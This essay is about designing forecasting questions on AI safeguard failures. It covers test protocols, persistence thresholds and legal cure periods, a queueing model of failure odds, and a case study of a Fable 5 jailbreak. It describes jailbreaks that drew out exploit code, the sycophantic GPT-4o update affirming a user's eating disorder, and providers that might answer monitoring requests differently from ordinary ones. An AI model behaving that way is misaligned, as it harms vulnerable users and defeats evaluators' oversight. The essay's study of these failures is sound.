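Somebody has to run the test, and it usually won't be the platform. According to Metaculus' *question writing* guidance, administrators reject questions that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they consider the question important enough. The question writer could name an outside tester who will publish the results. A panel of judges is another option. Metaculus has hosted a question on which organisation would have the most intelligent public AI model on December 31, 2024, with members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, as the judges.

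The tester may need the developer's permission. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six of the nine providers either explicitly restrict benchmarking or ban competing uses so broadly that the ban might cover it.

The criteria should state the product, interface, time of day, prompts, and number of failures needed for a Yes. They should also state how many times to try each prompt, because an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. When Chen and colleagues ran the opinion questions twice on each version of GPT-3.5, 2.8% of the answers differed between runs for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. If one bad answer is enough for a Yes, the result may depend on chance.

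Publishing the prompts too early would let the developer block those prompts and leave similar ones working. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the test regularly or giving qualified outsiders access to prompts that aren't public, though they expect this to only reduce the problem. Changing the test also makes results from different dates harder to compare. A reasonable compromise is to keep half of the prompts the same and replace the other half each time. Before each test, the tester could publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt list, a short code that later proves nobody altered the list.

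Testers should also use ordinary accounts where they can. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could try to recognise monitoring requests and give consistent answers only to those. They think this would be risky, since it could cause detectable inconsistencies elsewhere and damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

### Failures that nobody has found yet

Undiscovered flaws are a problem for this rule too. The phishing flaw already existed on March 3, but a test that day would probably have missed it.

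The writer can avoid this problem by asking about the test itself, for example whether the chatbot will write a phishing email in response to at least one of 200 listed prompts on March 3. If it doesn't, the answer is No, and the researcher's discovery on March 10 doesn't make that answer wrong. But the headline should make clear that the No covers only those prompts.

If the question writer wants to know whether any flaw existed, the criteria need a rule for later discoveries. They could count a flaw that somebody finds by April 30 if that person can show it was open on March 31. The proof might be a dated record of a conversation that day or a successful attempt on the same snapshot of the model. A later cut-off gives researchers more time to find flaws but makes the flaws harder to reproduce. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2023 that OpenAI kept its snapshots available for only a few months.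 Rerunning a snapshot also doesn't restore the filters that surrounded it on March 31.

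## The view that a failure should count only if it lasts

Suppose two chatbots start writing phishing emails on the same day. One company fixes the flaw within an hour, and the other leaves it open for a year. Under the ever-achieved rule, the question resolves Yes for both. A persistence threshold of 24 hours would count only failures still unfixed a day later, so only the second would resolve Yes.

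The case for a threshold is that good operators repair failures quickly. Davies's team jailbroke every model it tried, so a company can't realistically promise that its safeguards will never fail, but it can promise to watch for failures and fix them fast. Companies probably differ a lot in how well they do this, and forecasters have to consider those differences to predict whether a flaw will stay open for a week.

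A threshold also makes a question harder to manipulate. A trader who holds Yes shares can't win just by finding a jailbreak, because the company also has to leave the flaw unfixed.

A threshold is easy to confuse with an observation window because "a 30-day window" could mean either. If a flaw appears on day 5 after release and the company fixes it on day 6, it counts under a 30-day observation window but not under a 30-day threshold. A flaw that appears on day 40 and stays open until day 100 counts only under the threshold.

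If a question sets both a time window and a minimum duration, its writer also has to specify whether the duration can extend past the end of the window. Suppose the question covers failures in March that last at least seven days, and a flaw appears on March 28. If the seven days can't run into April, neither this flaw nor any other that appears in the last week of March can count.

### Waiting periods in existing questions

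Manifold's *Which months will Google OR OpenAI OR Anthropic release a new LLM* uses both a one-month observation window and a 24-hour persistence threshold. Each month resolves Yes if at least one of the three companies makes a new large language model publicly available during it. If the company soon withdraws the model, the release counts only if the model was available for at least 24 hours and the company's official pages documented it.

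The 24-hour clause is presumably there to keep an accidental release from deciding the market, but the criteria don't specify whether all 24 hours must fall in the same month. A model released at 6 p.m. on May 31 and withdrawn at 8 p.m. on June 1 would have been available for 26 hours, only six of them in May. The market goes by the first month of broad availability, which suggests May. The creator promises to "err on resolving no" in ambiguous cases.

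Requiring documentation from the company would work less well for failures, since companies have more reason to publicise a launch than a mistake.

Polymarket's earthquake markets have also used a 24-hour wait, but for a different purpose. An earthquake may be over within a minute, but Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* explains that the market stays open for 24 hours after the US Geological Survey registers a qualifying one, in case the agency revises the magnitude. In *Megaquake before August?*, someone proposed a resolution shortly after the agency reported a qualifying earthquake, which led to a dispute because the agency sometimes revises its data within hours.

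A question about AI failures could use the same kind of wait. After someone reports a jailbreak, the resolver would give others 24 hours to reproduce it or show that the report was false. A failure patched in the second hour would still count if someone had already confirmed it. A writer who requires a failure to "hold up for 24 hours" should therefore say whether the flaw has to last that long or only the evidence for it.

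A more recent Polymarket market, which the tracking site Orrery reproduces in *Will a 7.0+ earthquake occur worldwide by September 30?*, accepts revisions until the end of the third day after the deadline. An earthquake on September 1 would be open to revision for more than a month, and one on September 30 for only three days. Under the 24-hour wording, both would be open to revision for one day.

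Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher known for breaking machine-learning defences, wrote a Manifold question that applies a waiting condition to success instead of failure. The question, *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, is about when a leading model with downloadable weights will withstand jailbreaks and prompt injection, an attack that inserts new instructions into the text a model reads. Carlini counts a model as reliably withstanding them if no research papers show how to break it, people generally agree that breaking it is hard, and it "has been out for a while".

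A new model may have no known jailbreaks only because nobody has had time to look, so the wait makes sense. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Carlini co-wrote, argues that weak evaluations often held back research even on simple attacks, and that the problem is worse with language models. If researchers can't fully trust their tests, attacks by strangers over a long period provide evidence that a test before release can't.

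However, Carlini gives no length for "a while". A model released in October 2026 could qualify by January 1, 2028 if "a while" means one year, but not if it means two. It is also unclear how he would treat patched flaws. He doesn't require perfection and gives Linux and Chrome as examples of software that reliably withstands attacks, although researchers regularly find flaws in both and developers fix them. But his condition about research papers, read literally, would disqualify a model over one flaw, even if the developer fixed it the same week. Developers also can't patch copies of a model's weights that people have already downloaded.

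### Cure periods in law

Some laws include a *cure period*, which gives a violator time to fix a breach before the state can penalise it. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 1, 2026, sets this period at 60 days from when the state's attorney general notifies the company in writing. The attorney general can't sue before the 60th day, and can't sue at all if the company fixes the violation before then, provided it also sends a written statement that it has documented the fix and changed its internal policies to prevent a repeat.

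A violation can therefore last much longer than 60 days without a lawsuit. If it began on March 1 and the attorney general sent the notice on May 1, the company could fix it as late as June 29, 120 days after it began.

The Act wouldn't apply to most jailbreaks because it mainly prohibits deliberate conduct, such as deploying a system with the aim of encouraging self-harm, and a company isn't liable when someone else uses its system in a prohibited way. But it is a useful model for question writers because it specifies when the deadline starts running and what the company must do to meet it.

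California had a similar rule for privacy and abandoned it. Under the state's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, a business was in violation only if it failed to fix an alleged violation within 30 days of being notified, according to the old text in Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021). Under this wording, a business that broke the rules for a year but fixed the problem ten days after the notice had not violated the law.

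Xavier Becerra, then California's attorney general, wanted to remove the cure period. *SB 561 (Jackson)* (2019), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill to do so, quotes his reasons. He argued that some companies would break the law as a business decision, since the state probably wouldn't catch them soon and fixing a violation later might cost less than complying from the start. He said this would put honest businesses that had paid to comply early at a disadvantage. Advertising associations replied that the cure period gave businesses a powerful incentive to adjust their practices quickly, but the committee thought the opposite was arguably more likely.

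Voters ended the automatic cure period in 2020 by passing Proposition 24. *Proposition 24 Took Away the Only Good Thing in California's Privacy Legislation* (2020), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, defended the cure period as a common-sense grace period, while *California's Proposition 24*, from the privacy group EPIC, called it a loophole. The state's privacy agency may still give a business time to fix a violation. According to Justia's *2023 California Code*, the agency can consider whether the business intended to break the law and whether it voluntarily tried to fix the problem.

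This discretion suits an agency that can investigate each case. It works less well for a forecasting question, because forecasters would have to predict how lenient the resolver will be as well as how the company will behave.

The early results don't settle the argument between Becerra and the advertisers. MediaPost's *Most Companies Cure California Privacy Violations After Notices, AG Says* reported that three quarters of the businesses that received warning letters fixed the alleged violations within 30 days. The rest still had time left or were under investigation. Hutnik and Schneider (2021) noted in *CCPA Update* that the company had fixed the problem and paid no penalty in every example the attorney general had published. But the figures don't show how many businesses had put off complying until they received a warning, which was Becerra's concern.

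### The GPT-4o update under three thresholds

OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 is a good test case because the company published a timeline. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, the company knew something was wrong, and it released a new system prompt that night. On Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours, so the rollback ended around Tuesday, April 29, when OpenAI published its first explanation.

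Suppose forecasters had been asked whether OpenAI would leave a fault like this unfixed for more than 24 hours, 7 days or 30 days. The table gives the answer for each threshold.

| Clock starts | Time to new prompt | Time to full rollback | 24 hours | 7 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release, April 24 | About 3 days | About 5 days | Yes | No | No |
| Discovery, April 27 | Less than a day | About 2 days | Depends on which fix counts | No | No |
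| OpenAI's first post, April 29 | Already in place | Complete or nearly so | No | No | No |
| Formal notice | Clock never starts | Clock never starts | No | No | No |

With a threshold of 7 or 30 days, the answer is No regardless of when the clock starts. With a threshold of 24 hours, the answer depends heavily on the starting point. If the clock starts at discovery, the answer also depends on whether the new system prompt counts as a fix. OpenAI said only that the prompt was meant to "mitigate much of the negative impact", so a strict resolver would probably treat the rollback as the fix instead.

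The dates of release and discovery can both be disputed. The update reached some users on Thursday and others on Friday, and OpenAI hadn't announced it in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. If the expert testers' remarks before the release count as the discovery, the clock started before any ordinary user had the full update. OpenAI says it discovered the problem only after two days of monitoring.

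The last row of the table assumes a rule like the one in Texas, where the time allowed for a fix starts only when the company receives an official letter. OpenAI mentions no such letter in its account. Under this rule, a company that promptly fixes its own mistakes would never fail, but neither would one that ignored a fault nobody had formally reported.

### Choosing when the clock starts

Counting from release measures how long the flaw was available to anyone who might find it. This is reasonable for a question about whether the company tests its products properly before launch, but harsher for one about how the company responds to problems, because the count includes the nine days when nobody knew about the phishing flaw.

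Counting the days from release also gives some people a reason to keep quiet about flaws. Suppose the threshold is 30 days and a trader who holds Yes shares finds a flaw on day 5. Reporting it then would give the company 25 days to fix it before the threshold, so the trader would do better to wait until day 31. Counting from the day the company receives a report would instead give the trader a reason to report the flaw, since no time counts until then.

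Measuring a failure's duration from the day the company discovered it is fairer to the company, but outsiders may not be able to verify that date. When a company finds a flaw through its own monitoring, the resolver has to rely on the company's account. Even an honest company could give either the day of the first complaint or the day it understood the problem as the date of discovery.

The publication date is an easier starting point for measuring how long a flaw lasted, because anyone can check it. But security researchers often give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish it. Suppose a researcher privately reports the phishing prompt in January, the company fixes it in June, and the researcher publishes the next day. If the count starts at publication, the flaw lasted no time, although the company had known about it for five months.

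For a question about how well a company responds to failures, the period could sensibly start with the first documented report to the company or the first public report, whichever comes earlier. A private report usually leaves a dated email that the researcher can release later, but the criteria would need to set a deadline for releasing it. A company that found a flaw through its own monitoring and told nobody would still get extra time, which seems hard to avoid unless it has to disclose its internal records.

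### Short failures that do a lot of harm

A seven-day threshold would exclude the GPT-4o update, which lasted about five days, even though some of its answers could have been dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT provided them. OpenAI acknowledged that the update could validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions.

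The opening example, in which one company fixed its flaw in an hour and another took a year, also assumed that the two chatbots were otherwise alike. In its first post on the update, OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so at least 2.9 million people used it in an average hour, since a week has 168 hours. A chatbot with 10,000 weekly users would reach at most 520,000 people in a year, even if every week's users were new. A one-hour failure in ChatGPT could therefore affect more people than a year-long failure in the smaller product.

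A question writer could set the threshold by the number of affected users instead of the number of days. The user count is closer to what most people care about, but usually only the company knows it.

An exception for harm that a fix can't undo is more practical. In Texas, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that a court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it considers uncurable. California made a similar distinction for data breaches, where someone has already taken the data by the time the business fixes its security. Under the new rules, a business that suffered a breach because it lacked reasonable security can't escape penalties by adding that security within 30 days, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 24* (2020).

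A forecasting question could likewise count a failure immediately if the chatbot gives out working instructions for a weapon, and count other failures only if they last seven days. This exception answers the objection about severe harm fairly well, provided the question's writer lists the severe failures in advance. It would help less with the GPT-4o update, where the harm to any one user is hard to establish and may have depended on what the user did next.

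### Setting the threshold and keeping a flaw fixed

The length of the threshold can look arbitrary. California's privacy law allowed a cure period of 30 days, Texas allows 60, and another section of California's Civil Code allows 90 (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026). Clymer and colleagues admitted that their one-month figure was arbitrary. Under a seven-day threshold, a question would resolve No if the company fixed the flaw after 167 hours, but Yes if it took 169.

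Every deadline has some effect like this, including the closing date of an ordinary question, but the problem is more serious when the writer can't explain the choice of threshold. The writer could base the threshold on the company's own promise. If a developer says it will retrain its filters every 24 hours, as in the hypothetical safeguards that Clymer and colleagues describe, a question can ask whether any reported jailbreak keeps working for longer than that. The writer could also estimate how soon attackers could start using a published prompt on a large scale and set the threshold below that.

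The question writer can also avoid a threshold by asking how many days the longest failure will last. Fixes after 167 and 169 hours would then get nearly the same answer. Texas law similarly sets a penalty of $2,000 to $40,000 for each day a violation continues.

Deadlines also encourage companies to do only enough to meet them. A company with one day left may block the exact prompt in the report without fixing the underlying flaw, so the criteria have to define what counts as a fix. They also have to cover temporary fixes. If a failure counts only after seven days in a row, a company could turn on a strict filter for one day each week, and the flaw would be open for about 313 days a year without ever counting as a failure.

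Adding up all the days on which the flaw was open would prevent this. Alternatively, the question could require a fix to stay in place for 30 days before it counts. Texas deals with the same problem by making a company liable if it breaches the written statement it sent to the attorney general. The 30-day requirement would delay the answer to a forecasting question. If a flaw appears on March 28 and the company fixes it on April 3, the resolver would have to wait until May 3 to resolve the question as No.

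## How the choice of rule changes the probability

Someone who knows how often a chatbot fails and how long its fixes take can estimate the probability of a Yes under each rule. A simple model shows how much these estimates can differ.

In the model, failures serious enough to count begin at random, at a constant average rate *r*. Each stays open for a time *D*, which varies independently from one failure to the next. The question runs for a time *T*, no failure is open when it starts, and the resolver learns of every failure.

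"At random" means that a failure is equally likely to begin on any day, whatever happened before. If a period has *m* failures on average, the chance of having none is exp(−*m*), or *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power −*m*. For example, a chatbot with a 1-in-60 chance of a new failure each day has a (59/60)³⁶⁰ chance of getting through 360 days without one, or about 0.24%. The average number of failures over those days is 6, so the formula gives exp(−6), or about 0.25%. The results differ slightly because the formula lets failures begin at any moment, rather than at most once a day.

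To get the probability of a Yes, we need the average number of failures that count under each rule:

- **Ever-achieved:** Every failure counts, and there are *rT* on average, so the probability is 1 − exp(−*rT*).
- **Fixed date:** Only failures open on that date count. There are about *r* × mean *D* of them on average, so the probability is about 1 − exp(−*r* × mean *D*), provided *T* is much longer than *D*.
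- **Persistence of at least *w*:** A failure must begin at least *w* before the deadline to last long enough, and only a share P(*D* ≥ *w*) of failures do last that long. The probability is 1 − exp(−*r*(*T* − *w*) × P(*D* ≥ *w*)).

The fixed-date formula comes from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. In an infinite-server queue, customers arrive at random and each is served immediately. If the customers are failures and the service is the repair, the number of customers being served is the number of open failures. In the long run, the chance that any are open depends only on the arrival rate and the average repair time. If the average is ten days, the chance is the same whether every repair takes ten days or most take one day and a few take months. *The Physics of the Mt/G/∞ Queue*, a 1993 paper on these queues, calls this the "insensitivity property".

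*T* has to be much longer than *D* because the model starts with no open failures. On the third day, for instance, no failure can have been open for more than three days, so fewer are open than usual.

### An invented example

Suppose a chatbot fails once every two months on average, and repairs take ten days on average. The question runs for 12 months of 30 days each. Repair times are exponential, so an open failure has the same chance of being fixed each day, however long it has been open. These numbers are invented.

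The table also shows what happens if the developer makes repairs twice as fast, or if failures become half as frequent.

| Rule | Original case | Repairs average 5 days | One failure every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever-achieved | 99.8% | 99.8% | 95% |
| Fixed date | 15% | 8% | 8% |
| Open at least 7 days | 95% | 77% | 77% |
| Open at least 30 days | 24% | 1.4% | 13% |

In the original case, the same chatbot from the same developer has a 99.8% chance of a Yes under the ever-achieved rule and a 15% chance under the fixed-date rule. Faster repairs don't change the ever-achieved probability, because its formula doesn't include the average repair time, *D*. They do lower the fixed-date probability, which depends only on the product of *D* and the failure rate. Halving the failure rate lowers that probability as much as halving *D* does, so if it falls from 15% to 8%, you can't tell whether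 failures became rarer or repairs became faster.

The seven-day threshold has the same problem here, but only by coincidence. Half of the repairs in the original case take longer than 6.9 days, so about half of the failures reach the threshold. When repairs become twice as fast, only about a quarter reach it, which has nearly the same effect as halving the number of failures.

With a 30-day threshold, faster repairs matter much more than rarer failures because they reduce the share of failures that last 30 days by a factor of 20, from 5% to 0.25%. A question writer who mainly wants to know how fast a company fixes failures should choose a threshold well above its usual repair time, but not so far above that the answer is almost certainly No.

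The persistence formula assumes that the full 30 days must fall within the question's period. Allowing them to run past the deadline would raise the probability only from 24% to 26%, but this choice matters far more for a question that covers a single month.

### How much the answer can teach

One simple measure of how much room a question leaves for good forecasting is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of a Yes. This is the average Brier score of a forecaster who knows only *p*. A perfect forecaster would score 0, so *p*(1 − *p*) is the most that extra knowledge can improve the score on average.

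In the original case, the variance of the outcome is 0.0025 for the ever-achieved rule, 0.05 for the seven-day threshold, 0.13 for the fixed date and 0.18 for the 30-day threshold. The maximum is 0.25, when the chance of a Yes is 50%. The 30-day question leaves more than 70 times as much room for good forecasting as the ever-achieved question. A No on the ever-achieved question would be very informative, but it would happen only about once in 400 years like this one.

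For an answer to be worth knowing, a high value isn't enough, because the answer also has to be more likely under some conditions than others. A coin toss has the maximum value of 0.25, but its result provides no information about safeguards.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a developer's repairs are equally likely to average ten days or five, and knows that failures come every two months. After a Yes on the 30-day question, the forecaster should be 95% confident that repairs average ten days. After a No, that probability is 44%, close to the original 50%. On the seven-day question, a No is more informative than a Yes, because the probability falls to 19% after a No but rises only to 55% after a Yes. Either answer to the ever-achieved question leaves it at 50%.

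An ever-achieved question can still be useful if it covers less time. In the original case, the chance of at least one failure within 42 days is 50%. If failures were half as frequent, it would be about 30%. Over a full year, the two probabilities are 99.8% and 95%, so a 42-day window distinguishes the two failure rates much better.

The rule also becomes more useful when safeguards improve a lot. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports the 40-fold difference in effort that Davies described between two models. If a similar improvement made failures 40 times rarer in the invented example, the ever-achieved probability would fall from 99.8% to 14%.

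A fixed-date question stays uncertain almost until it closes. *Using infinite server queues with partial information for occupancy prediction* (2023) deals with a similar problem, where an observer knows how many customers are in a queue but not when each one arrived. Suppose forecasters check the chatbot 14 days before the date. If one failure is open, the chance of a Yes is 34%, since the developer may not fix it in time and another may begin. If none is open, the chance is 12%. The ever-achieved question would almost certainly have resolved months earlier.

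### What real repair times look like

To use the model for a real chatbot, a forecaster needs the chatbot's failure rate and repair times, and companies publish very little about either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that confidentiality agreements hide how quickly companies respond to jailbreaks. They propose an independent organisation that would publish how often each AI model is jailbroken and how long the fixes take.

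The best detailed data cover outages rather than safeguards. In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) collected the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI reported on their public status pages up to August 2024. On average, ChatGPT had an incident every 4.01 days and each took 3.64 hours to resolve. In the model, this gives about a 4% chance that an incident is open at any moment, and a near certainty of at least one in a year.

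The probability also depends on what counts as a failure. Some incidents cause only minor problems, and the outage records that Chu and colleagues collected imply that ChatGPT was fully or partly down only about 0.6% of the time. A fixed-date question about outages would therefore be about a sixth as likely to resolve yes as one about incidents.

An average repair time can also be very misleading when a rule uses a persistence threshold. If ChatGPT's repair times were exponentially distributed, only about one incident in 700 would last a full day, and the chance of at least one such incident in a 360-day year would be 12%. But Chu and colleagues found that 6% of incidents across OpenAI's services lasted more than a day. If the same share applied to ChatGPT, the chance of at least one in a year would be over 99%. The fixed-date estimate would still be about 4%, because it depends only on the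 average.

Safeguard failures probably take longer to fix than outages. Users notice an outage at once, while a jailbreak may be known only to the people using it. The few published repair times for AI security flaws vary enormously:

- OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found them, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the report.
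- SecurityWeek describes AgentForger, a flaw that let an attacker email instructions to a hidden agent. The security company Zenity reported it to OpenAI on June 4, 2026, and OpenAI fixed it by June 8.
- SC Media reported data from Cobalt, a company that tests its customers' software for security flaws. The flaws in AI systems that customers did fix usually took between a week and a month.

In the invented example, the fixed-date probability would be 2% if the chatbot's average repair time were one day, 6% if it were four days, and 28% if it were 20 days. A forecaster who relied on one of these sources could be off by a factor of ten or more.

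The fastest times may also be unrepresentative, because companies can choose which repairs to publicise. OpenAI's post gives a repair time for the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent but none for the more than a dozen reports it received from the UK institute. Cobalt's data are limited in a different way, because they cover many companies' AI systems and not just the leading chatbots. According to Cobalt's *2026 AI and Pentesting Pulse Report* (2026), some organisations fix critical AI flaws 4.5 times as fast as their peers.

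Ordinary software has a much longer record of repair times. *SoK* (2026), a review of how language models are used in security research, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that gives software makers 120 days to fix a reported flaw. For the flaws that makers fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Many makers seem to work to the deadline, so their repair times are unlikely to be exponential. For flaws like these, a 90-day threshold could give a very different answer from a 120-day one.

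### Failures that cluster after release

People rush to attack a new model, so failures are probably more common in the weeks after its release. Suppose the invented chatbot still has six failures a year on average, but three come in the first 30 days and the other three are spread over the remaining 330. The ever-achieved probability is still 99.8%, because it depends only on the average total for the year. The probabilities for the two persistence thresholds hardly change.

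The fixed-date probability now falls from 61% on day 30 to 9% on day 360, whereas it is 15% on both dates when failures are evenly spread. Someone comparing two chatbots on the same day could therefore mistake a newer chatbot for a worse one.

The formula for a changing failure rate adds up the failures that began at each earlier time, multiplied by the chance that each is still open. *Flattening the Curve* (2020) uses it to relate the number of new infections in an epidemic to the number of patients in hospital:

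average number open at time *t* = ∫ *r*(*u*) × P(*D* > *t* − *u*) d*u*, over all times *u* up to *t*

When the rate of new failures changes over time, the average repair time is not enough to determine the chance that a failure is open. *The Physics of the Mt/G/∞ Queue* shows that after a period of falling arrivals, more customers (here, failures) are still being served if service times (here, repair times) vary more. On day 45 of the example, the chance of an open failure is 25% if repair times are exponential with an average of ten days, but only 9% if every repair takes exactly ten days. The difference arises because fixed ten-day repairs to failures from the busy first month are all finished by day 45, while some exponential ones may not be.

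Outages also cluster. Chu and colleagues found that the number of OpenAI incidents in a month was correlated with the numbers up to three months earlier. A forecaster who has just seen several failures should therefore usually expect failures in the next few weeks to be more frequent than the yearly average.

### Several reports from one weakness

A single weakness can produce several reports, and a forecaster who counts each report as a separate failure will overestimate the failure rate. *Assess and Summarize* (2023) examined more than 6,000 outages in Microsoft's cloud services and found an average of 9.36 related incidents per outage.

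Suppose the invented chatbot's six reports a year come from only two weaknesses, each reported three times and fixed by a single patch. The probability of a failure then falls from 99.8% to 86% under the ever-achieved rule, from 15% to 5% under the fixed-date rule, and from 24% to 9% if the failure must last 30 days.

If each report needs its own repair, the fixed-date probability is about 10%. The average number of open reports is the same as when all six are unrelated, but the reports tend to be open at the same time, so there are more days with none open. *On the Distributions of Infinite Server Queues with Batch Arrivals* (2018) covers this case as a queue in which customers arrive in groups but each has their own service time.

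Before estimating a rate from a list of jailbreaks, a forecaster should check how many of them use the same method, because one flaw that a dozen people post about would otherwise be counted as a dozen failures.

### Failures that nobody finds or fixes

Some failures never reach the resolver, because a researcher who finds a jailbreak may have no official way to report it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI companies and found that only 64% had a channel for reporting security flaws, and only 18% explicitly recognised flaws specific to AI.

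If the public learns of a random half of the failures, every probability in the example is the same as if failures were half as frequent. The ever-achieved probability is 95%, and the fixed-date probability is 8%. A developer whose failures go unnoticed therefore looks exactly like one that has fewer failures. If the public learns of only one failure in ten, the ever-achieved probability falls to 45%, even though the chatbot almost certainly failed.

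Data on repair times include only the failures that people noticed, which are not a random sample. People are likely to miss a failure that a routine update removes after a few hours, so known failures may have lasted longer than typical ones. But a failure that nobody finds may stay open for years and never appear in the data.

Failures that people find but developers don't fix can distort an estimate even more. Barton-Cooper says he emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, with evidence that its model had given instructions for building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A list of completed fixes would omit this case if the flaw is still open. SC Media reported that AI flaws were less likely to be fixed than other kinds. The median in *SoK* covers only flaws that software makers fixed.

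Suppose the developer of the invented chatbot fixes nine failures in ten, taking ten days on average, and never fixes the rest. Someone who looked only at completed repairs would still estimate a 15% chance of an open failure on the last day of the year, but the real chance would be 53% because the unfixed failures accumulate. The chance of a failure lasting at least 30 days would rise from 24% to 55%.

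Even for known failures, the start date is often missing. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compiled 9,001 AI incidents but could date the start of the harm for only 4,276. The records of the other incidents are not enough to calculate how long the failure lasted, so a forecaster who needs *D* should try several plausible values and see how much the probability changes.

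## What a patch fixes and how serious the failure was: the Fable 5 case

To estimate how often a chatbot fails, we first have to decide which events count as failures. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disagreed about one jailbreak. Officials restricted two of Anthropic's newest models because of it. Anthropic called it minor, but also trained a new filter to block it.

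Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strict filters against requests that could help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Anyone who got past all of Fable 5's filters would have had something close to Mythos 5, which is probably why officials took a reported bypass so seriously.

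### From release to return

One researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and shared examples. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company added that its strongest protections are classifiers that run separately from the model, so they stay on even if someone persuades the model to stop refusing. This is Anthropic's assessment, but a resolver who accepted the examples without checking which model produced them could have got the answer wrong.

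A report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had far greater consequences. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about a jailbreak the researchers had found. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

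On June 12, the government told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source close to the company said it had 90 minutes to do so. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow and not a full jailbreak.

The formal order, an export-control directive, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and they were offline by about 10 p.m.

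The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 with "added security limitations", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

### How serious the finding was

Both sides agreed that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do something its filters normally block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

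Anthropic mainly argued that other models could do the same. It says that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. If these tests are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing that wasn't already available from other models.

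The company also keeps a "safety margin" around the behaviour it wants to prevent, so Fable 5's filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. A *minor* jailbreak gets through only requests within this margin. A *narrow harmful* jailbreak elicits one kind of dangerous behaviour, and a *universal* jailbreak elicits a whole class of it. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 as minor.

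That classification is debatable. In July, Anthropic published a list of what it wants the filters to stop. The list puts finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find in a low-risk category, and developing exploits in a high-risk category that the company intends to block. The demonstration code in Amazon's report arguably belongs in the high-risk category, in which case the jailbreak went past the margin at least once. Anthropic would presumably reply that code isn't dangerous if any of eight models can write it.

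Officials rejected the comparison with other models. They said the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, and one told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar set by Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the restrictions would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

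Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. This doesn't fit well with singling out Fable 5. In its official statement, Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions.

The main outside reviewer was Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who has advised the US government on export controls. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), she says that the researchers tested only known vulnerabilities and code they had planted flaws in, and that the paper discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code. She considered the government's response an overreaction. Her opinion carries weight because she had read the paper, though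 she got it from Anthropic.

Her description also exposes a weakness in Anthropic's argument. Other models may well find flaws that are already public or that somebody planted for a test. Their success shows what Amazon demonstrated, but not necessarily what the same technique could have extracted from Fable 5 on a harder target. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos. The government never publicly explained why it thought otherwise, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no specific details. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case, but a resolver would be relying mostly on Anthropic's own tests.

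### Four questions about one model

The table shows how four questions written before the release would have resolved. A "known technique" is one that somebody had reported before the date in the question. Here, that is the technique in Amazon's report.

| Question | Answer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Will anyone bypass Fable 5's cyber safeguards by June 30? | Yes | The output may have been harmless |
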